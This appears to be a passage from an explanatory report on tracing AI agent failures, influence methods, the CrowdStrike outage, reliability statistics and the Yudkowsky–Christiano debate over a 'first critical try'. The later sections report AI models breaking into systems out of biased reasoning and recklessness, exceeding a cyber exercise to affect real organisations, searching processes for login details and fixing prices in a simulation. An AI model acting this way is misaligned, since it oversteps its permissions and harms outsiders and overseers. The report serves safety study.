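| DeFA with the model GLM-5.2, all logs | 72% | 53% |

Short logs average nine steps and long ones 29, so a random guess would find the right step about 11% of the time in short logs and 3% in long ones. Judging from Claude's percentages, there were only 63 short and 28 long logs, so the 36% for long logs has a standard error of nine percentage points.

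In one log, agents had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten lists. One agent retrieved a table at step 12, another compared the lists at step 16, and the answer at step 19 was five instead of six. The table correctly placed *Demon Slayer* tenth, but the second agent had replaced it with the eleventh film. DeFA traced the wrong count to step 16, as the human annotator had.

DeFA did much better on *Who&When Pro* (2026), finding the right step in 80% of the 300 runs tested. The full collection has 12,326 failed runs with known causes. To make each one, researchers replayed the start of a successful run exactly and then injected an error. Simply giving GLM-5.2 the whole log and asking for the step worked 70% of the time on Who&When Pro but only 18% on Who&When. Injected errors may be easier to spot, or the human labels in the older collection may often be debatable.

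*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that labels identifying the step that caused a failure can be debatable. Three experts marked the steps that caused failures in 289 logs, and they disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would let it start by writing code.

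Clearer instructions may reduce this disagreement. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave three annotators shared guidance and asked them to identify the earliest point at which someone could usefully intervene. All three chose the same point in 74% of 536 failures.

Wrong attributions do less harm when ranking agents by how many failures they cause than when repairing an individual failure. Zhang and colleagues found that their methods did better in aggregate than on individual cases. Suppose one agent causes 70 of 100 failures and another causes 30, and a method identifies the right one two times in three. It will attribute about 57 failures to the first agent and 43 to the second. The ranking is still correct, although the gap is only a third of its true size. But a method that tends to attribute failures to one agent could reverse the ranking.

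### Changing one thing and running it again

Someone reading a log may mistake something that accompanied a failure for its cause, even when the explanation is convincing. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) shows how this can create a false skew. In one collection of attacks on agents, about 85% of the successful attacks reached the agent through a response from an online service, but so did about 85% of all the attacks in the classified test cases, so the figure is not evidence that this route made attacks more likely to succeed. Microsoft checked for the same kind of false skew before it blamed a driver that most of the crashing computers had in common.

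Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that researchers should restore the agent to the moment before the failure, change only the part of its history they suspect, and let it continue. They cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues, who gave models identical wrong statements but varied their apparent source. Models openly corrected a statement 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it seemed to come from a user or tool than when it seemed to be their own earlier reasoning. Because only the apparent source changed, this is good evidence that it caused the difference.

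Restoring the moment exactly is difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with a simple program in place of a model, in an environment where tools failed at random. They saved 24 states and restored each one five times. The five copies always agreed, but they differed from the original run in nine of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20%. The saved state had left out the current position in the random number sequence. Once the researchers restored that too, every copy matched the original.

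Real agents are even less repeatable. Luan and colleagues reran the 536 failed tasks from the beginning with the model's randomness setting at zero and saw the same failure only 68% of the time. Feeding the agents their recorded results up to a chosen point raised this to 81%.

If a failure recurs in 68% of runs, a useless fix has about a one-in-three chance of appearing to work on the first run. The chance that the failure is absent from five runs in a row is 0.32⁵, or about one in 300, so a developer needs several runs to judge a fix.

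Luan and colleagues also compared ways of repairing the failures. Methods that restarted the whole task, with up to three attempts, repaired at most 6.9% of them. A single correction at the suspicious step repaired 20%, which supports looking for that step, though most failures remained.

### From an answer back to the training data

If a model learned a mistake in training, its developers might look for the training examples that caused the mistake. They could remove an example, retrain the model and check whether the mistake remained, but repeating this for millions of examples would take far too much computation. Influence methods estimate the effect of removing an example without retraining the model.

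These methods use gradients. A text's gradient lists how fast the model's error on that text would change as each weight increased. A training step on one example moves the weights a small distance η against its gradient, g₁. The model's error on another text, with gradient g₂, then changes by about

−η × (g₁ · g₂)

where the dot means multiplying the two lists weight by weight and adding the results. Suppose a model has only two weights, and the gradient for the wrong answer "62" is (3, 1). For a training example with gradient (2, −1), the product is 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5. Its error on "62" falls, so learning from this example makes "62" more likely. For an example with gradient (−1, 3), the product is zero, so it has almost no effect.

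Influence functions extend this idea by accounting for how the other examples would pull the weights back. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied them to models with up to 52 billion weights and found that influence was typically spread over many training texts. When a failure has many influences like this, deleting the ten most influential texts would probably change little. A false fact that appears in only a few documents should be easier to trace.

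### What a model's internals show

Another approach is to look for the cause in a model's internal activity. Zheng and colleagues tried this with small models reading the agent logs. When asked, Qwen 7B named the right step in at most 14% of the short logs, while a probe reading its internal activity found the step in 48%. The researchers conclude that models' internal activity contains information about the failure that is missing from their answers.

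The comparison favours the probe, which was trained on logs with the failing step marked. It might have learned, for example, where mistakes usually occur. In a second experiment, the researchers found the parts of the model that paid most attention to the failing step and used them to steer the parts that produce the answer, which raised accuracy to 30%. Choosing those parts also required marked logs, but the result suggests that some of the information was already in the model.

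To repair a model directly, engineers would need to know what its components do. One such component is the neuron, a small unit that combines many numbers into one. The standard view is that a single neuron mixes unrelated concepts, so switching it off to prevent one failure would disturb other behaviour. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire disputes this view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), and estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job. The estimate treats a neuron's positive and negative values separately, so a neuron could still have two main jobs, one for positive values and one for negative.

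Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. This only partly supports Cammarata, since a neuron could still contribute different concepts at different times.

Even if Cammarata is right that a neuron can have one job, a failure may involve many neurons. A neuron that responds to agreement might contribute to flattery, but it might also help the model confirm a correct answer. Thousands of other neurons could contribute to the same flattering sentence. Clearer neurons would make it easier to search for a cause, but the cause might not be small.

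### Does a fix remove the cause?

A patch can stop a crash without correcting the bug, as many AI-written patches for Linux did. Training can also remove a symptom without correcting its cause. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) compared several ways to improve the behaviour of older Claude models, using a test that placed them in fictional dilemmas. Training on cases like those in the test improved the models' scores on that test, but not on separate audits.

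A model can do well on such a test by learning to behave well in general or only in stories that resemble the test. Both give the same score, so developers need audits that look quite different from the training examples.

Other training carried over much better. When the researchers trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

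This success may not be typical. Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement, not a measurement, but it comes from researchers at the company whose experiments gave the more hopeful result.

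A training change is also harder to inspect than a code patch:

| | Code patch | Training change |
|---|---|---|
| Reading it | A programmer can read the changed lines | Billions of weights may change, and nobody can read their meaning |
| Testing it | Tests can target the functions that use the changed code | Any behaviour might change, so tests can only sample |
| Reversing it | Programmers can often remove one patch and keep later ones | Engineers can restore the old weights, but lose all later training |

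Written instructions are easier to inspect, and a developer can delete one that does harm, as Anthropic did with its word limits. Trace2Skill is a system that turns lessons from past runs into instructions for future ones. When Deng and colleagues gave it DeFA's diagnoses, accuracy on new tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with Trace2Skill alone.

But one training change can remove a whole class of failures, which a patch seldom does. Correcting the division in `average` doesn't fix a faulty division elsewhere in the school program, whereas the training on ethical advice improved Claude's behaviour in situations the training examples did not describe. The nearest equivalent in ordinary software is moving to a language such as Rust, which prevents many kinds of memory error, but programmers must then rewrite the old code. A training change can also cause harm just as widely, as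 happened with ChatGPT's flattery.

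## Can counting failures guard against one that must not happen once?

Crash reporting works only when failures are frequent, are reported automatically and can be traced to something fixable. The harm must also be bearable while the reports accumulate, a condition that makers of office software rarely have to think about. Nobody is much worse off if four hundred schools each lose a class average before a programmer corrects the division by zero.

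If a maker fixes a bug after *d* failures, and each failure does harm *h*, users suffer about *d* × *h* before the fix. This can be too much because millions of moderate failures may happen before anyone can react, or because a single failure may do more harm than anyone can accept.

### Seventy-eight minutes in July 2024

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Falcon, its program for detecting attacks on Windows computers. Part of Falcon runs in the core of Windows, where a crash stops the whole machine. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the new detection rules used 21 values, but the code supplied only 20. When Falcon looked for the missing value, it read memory outside the list of values, and Windows crashed with a blue screen. Falcon loads early each time Windows starts, so many machines crashed again at every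 restart.

Few bugs have met the conditions for crash reporting as well as the one in CrowdStrike's update. The failures were obvious, every affected machine failed in the same way, and CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. But Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the update had already affected 8.5 million devices, just under 1% of all Windows machines. At the average rate of 1,800 machines a second, about a million would have crashed even if CrowdStrike had withdrawn the update in ten minutes.

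Withdrawing the update protected only the machines that had not yet received it. On most of the others, someone had to start Windows in a recovery mode and delete a file by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed procedures. Six days later, CrowdStrike's chief executive said that over 97% of the company's Windows installations were running again. Microsoft studied crash reports from some of the affected machines and confirmed the faulty memory read, but too late to prevent any of the damage.

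CrowdStrike had released four earlier sets of rules of the same type since March without trouble. All four accepted anything for the twenty-first value, so Falcon never had to read it. Those releases therefore gave no evidence about whether a rule that used the value would work.

CrowdStrike has since begun to release such updates in stages. If it had started with 1% of the machines that crashed, 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. Staged release reduces *d* but not *h*.

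### How many tests show that a failure is rare?

When a single failure would be a disaster, engineers want to show in advance that it is very unlikely. The most direct evidence is a long series of tests without a failure. Suppose that a system fails in a fraction *p* of demands, where a demand is an occasion on which it has to act, such as shutting down a reactor. The chance that it passes *n* independent demands in a row is

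(1 − p)ⁿ

A system that fails once in 1,000 demands has a 1% chance of passing 4,602 in a row. Littlewood explains that 4,602 demands without a failure therefore support 99% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000. The same tests support 90% confidence in a rate below one in 2,000, but only 50% confidence in a rate below about one in 6,700.

For small values of *p*, the amount of testing needed for 99% confidence is about 4.6/*p*. The same formula works for hours of running time if failures occur at a constant rate:

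| Rate to be shown | Hours without a failure | Time on one machine |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 in 1,000 hours | 4,600 | 6 months |
| Under 1 in a million hours | 4.6 million | 525 years |
| Under 1 in a billion hours | 4.6 billion | 525,000 years |

The last row is a real requirement. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the rule that critical equipment on airliners should fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. This rule is stricter than any one passenger needs, but a fleet of 1,000 aircraft in service for 30 years would still have about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure.

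Littlewood and Strigini also work out what an observer should believe who starts with no opinion about the failure rate. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance that the system will run for another *t* hours without one is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance that it will run for another million without one is about one in 1,000. To have an even chance of running for another billion hours without a failure, it must already have run for a billion without one. An engineer who tests a system for only 1,000 hours and concludes that it will probably last a million must have believed that before the tests began.

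A billion computers could run 4.6 billion hours of testing in less than five hours. But they would be users' computers, so the software would have to be released to be tested. Bishop and Bloomfield's limit on the failure rate, N/(et), has the same drawback, since even a program with a single bug needs 368 million hours of use before the limit falls to one failure in a billion hours.

Simulation avoids this problem, and in a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini note that cheaper computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the software that judges the results can recognise a failure. Littlewood gives an example in which more than 17,000 tests without a failure lower an assessor's confidence in a system from 99.6% to 66.8%. The assessor had some doubt about the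 judging software from the start, and the perfect score made it more likely that this software was missing failures. The example depends on particular starting beliefs, so it shows that the effect is possible but not that it is common.

### What other evidence would do?

Littlewood and Strigini consider several substitutes for testing, including the record of the method that produced the system. If the method has succeeded in all *n* previous uses, an observer who started with no opinion should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes that is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance of failure. The formula assumes that the new system is the same kind as the old ones.

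A mathematical proof can show that a program matches its formal description, but not that the description matches the world, and the proof may itself contain a mistake. Redundancy means running two systems so that one can act if the other fails. If each fails once in 1,000 demands and the failures are independent, both fail once in a million demands. But experiments have found that separately written programs fail together more often than independence would predict, because some inputs are difficult for every programmer.

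Combining these kinds of evidence helps, but not by the several powers of ten needed to meet the strictest requirements. Littlewood and Strigini argue that confidence in very high reliability has to start from strong beliefs with a scientific basis. A simple design that differs only slightly from one with years of good service could supply some of that basis. In their 2011 article they give more weight to evidence that a program contains no bugs, which is a realistic aim for a few lines of code but not for Windows. They also deny having set a fixed numerical limit, because what engineers can show depends on the system and on how much testing they can do.

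Their most practical suggestion is to design the rest of the system so that nobody has to rely on near-perfect software. British nuclear guidelines, for example, didn't allow anyone to claim that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. The protection system at the Sizewell B reactor had to fail less than once in ten million, so engineers paired a software system with a hardwired one. According to Littlewood, regulators weren't confident that the software would fail only once in 10,000 demands, and accepted one in 1,000 instead. They licensed the reactor after deciding that the hardwired system was ten times more reliable than they had thought.

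Multiplying the two figures still gives a one in ten million chance that both systems fail, but only if they fail independently. Independence is more plausible between software and hardwired circuits than between two programs. By 2007, nobody had reported a software failure in operation at Sizewell B. The Airbus A320, whose flight controls depend on software, had also achieved a low accident rate after several early accidents. Both records are reassuring, but regulators had to make their decisions before either record existed.

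### The argument that there is only one try

Some researchers argue that advanced AI will have to meet a requirement of this kind with no second system behind it. An AI is aligned if it pursues the goals its makers intended. In *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022), a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that people must align AI on the "first critical try", the first time they run an AI intelligent enough to kill everyone if it is not aligned. He thinks researchers could solve the problem with a hundred years and unlimited retries, as they have solved other hard problems.

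In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare the task to launching a space probe. Engineers can test the parts on the ground, but conditions in space are different, and they can't bring the probe back for repairs.

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, John Wentworth (2022) argues that most of the danger from AI lies in cases where engineers can't use their normal method of building something, seeing what goes wrong and improving it. Where that method works, people will probably use it and avoid disaster. It doesn't work if the first failure is fatal or if nobody recognises the failure. Unrecognised failures become more likely when training rewards answers for looking good to people, as ChatGPT's flattery did. The argument gives a reason to direct research at these cases, but no estimate of how likely they are.

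The conclusion that learning from failures can't prevent an AI catastrophe depends on several premises, and a critic needs to reject only one:

- Some future AI will be able to do enormous harm that nobody can undo.
- If its goals are seriously wrong, it will do that harm before anyone corrects them.
- Experiments with weaker AIs will not teach researchers enough to get the goals right beforehand.
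- Other safeguards, including other AIs, will not contain the damage.
- Companies will build and run such an AI anyway.

The premise about experiments matters most for the comparison with crash reporting. Yudkowsky supports it by arguing that some problems will first appear only in a dangerous AI. A weak AI has no opportunity to overpower its makers, so its behaviour can't show what it would do with one. An AI's abilities may also grow so quickly that several safeguards stop working at once. CrowdStrike's four successful releases are a small example of a record that couldn't reveal a fault, because none of them triggered it. However, CrowdStrike could have found its bug by trying the new rules on one spare computer, and Yudkowsky's argument requires that no such safe test exists for a dangerous AI.

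### Christiano, Narayanan and Kapoor reply

Paul Christiano (2022), who has worked on alignment at OpenAI and elsewhere, answered Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. Christiano agrees that the first critical try has to succeed, but thinks researchers can learn a great deal from failures before it. They can produce small versions of alignment failures on purpose, try out remedies and measure how well they understand a model's internal workings. Most engineering proceeds this way, and a space programme also learns from probes that fail.

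Christiano also expects a less sudden jump. He thinks that before any AI can overpower humanity with exotic technology, weaker AIs will have greatly accelerated research, including alignment research, or done serious harm by more ordinary means. But he concedes that nothing forces a company to solve the problem before it builds a more powerful AI, and that there may be no single alarming event that persuades everyone to stop. He therefore considers the institutional problem much harder than usual, but thinks the scientific problem differs less from the usual one.

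Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), computer scientists at Princeton, question whether anyone will give an AI so much power in one step. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish what an AI can do from what people allow it to control. Organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. An AI will have to handle less important decisions reliably long before it makes important ones, and one that badly misreads its instructions would fail at that earlier stage.

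They also recommend resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Better defences against cyberattacks, for instance, help whether the attacker is a person or an AI. Like the second system at Sizewell B, resilience doesn't require anyone to prove that the first safeguard will never fail.

Gradual adoption offers less protection if systems can gain trust and access in other ways. Falcon was trusted to run in the core of millions of computers because it had worked well for years, and one update stopped those computers. Claude Mythos 5 reached the internet in 2026 because of a configuration mistake, although nobody had decided that it was reliable enough to be there. Resilience also assumes that enough people and institutions remain able to respond, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny.

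### Do small failures warn of large ones?

Much of the disagreement is about whether frequent small failures share causes with the catastrophic one. Suppose a flaw produces failures of varying severity, and one in 1,000 is catastrophic. If engineers correct the flaw after ten failures, the chance of a catastrophe before then is 1%. If they wait for 1,000 failures, it is 63%. Small failures can thus help prevent a catastrophe, but only if engineers act on them early.

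If the catastrophe has a separate cause, engineers could eliminate every small failure without making the catastrophe any less likely. In a mixed case, the cause may be the same, but the AI's growing abilities raise the share of failures that are catastrophic from one in a million to one in ten. Engineers would then have years of warnings, but also years of evidence that the failures did little harm. The methods for forecasting rare behaviour described earlier don't settle which case applies, because they extrapolate for a given model and not for a more capable successor.

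Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of its models' break-ins contains evidence for shared causes. It attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and to recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a task. Earlier tests had revealed milder forms of both. Claude Fable 5 found reasons to fix prices in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical, and Claude Mythos Preview searched a computer's running processes for users' login details. Anthropic concludes that the break-ins were more severe than these cases but not a new kind of failure.

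In response to the break-ins, Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise in which Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. More alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, which may explain part of the improvement. The 30% rate is still high, and it may not apply outside the laboratory. The newer models acted harmfully only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in this test.

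The same assessment is also evidence that seeing mild failures does not always help predict severe ones. Anthropic had seen the milder cases, yet its audits before release did not predict behaviour this severe. It had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It searched its training data for a single root cause and did not find one. People connected the small failures to the larger ones only after the larger ones had happened.

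In one of the incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack when it identified the target as real. That could have been falsely reassuring. When researchers reran the model from different points in the transcript, it usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

Outside testers saw harmful behaviour often enough to count it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, set Mythos 5 the exercise of retrieving a piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off.

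At a rate of nine in 43, ten runs have about a 90% chance of showing the behaviour at least once, so a small test would have been enough to find this failure if someone had thought of the right one. But the test itself harmed outsiders. That was tolerable for a model with Mythos 5's abilities but would not be for one that could do irreversible damage.

Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, treats the year's incidents as a warning. In one, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Benton thinks Anthropic has avoided anything as severe partly through luck, and expects much worse if progress continues at this pace without more attention to safety. The prediction is informed, but the incidents alone don't establish that a catastrophe would have the same causes.

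### Safe because of limited ability

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models posed little risk of catastrophe as of July. One reason it gives is that experience with earlier Claude models makes severe, undiscovered misalignment unlikely in the current ones. This resembles an argument from a method's good record. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, even ten safe models would leave an 8% chance that the next is unsafe. Anthropic has other evidence, including tests of the current models, so its estimate can reasonably be lower. But the report lists as a limitation that abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale." If they did, experience with smaller models would be a poor guide.

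METR, the outside evaluation group, reviewed this part of the case in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because safeguards or alignment training had made them safe. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but removed nothing.

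If METR is right, these models have done only bearable harm mainly because they were not capable of much worse. A low count of serious incidents would then be weak evidence that a more capable model would cause few, even if it had exactly the same flaws.

The limits of AI models' abilities are also becoming harder to establish. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper bound on the model's abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research were growing fast and getting harder to measure.

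AI that speeds up AI research could shorten the time between a tolerable failure and an intolerable one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that nobody can confidently limit the risk of losing control of AI, even for the coming months, because nobody knows whether self-improving AI will suddenly become far more powerful.

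Releasing an AI in stages, as CrowdStrike now does with its updates, would help if each copy could harm only the people using it, but not if the AI could do irreversible harm from a single computer, because that could happen in the first stage. Any decision to run such an AI would have to rely on evidence gathered beforehand, and Cotra thinks companies' current safety claims are too vague for outsiders to confirm or refute. Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of the underlying evidence so that other scientists can check the conclusions.
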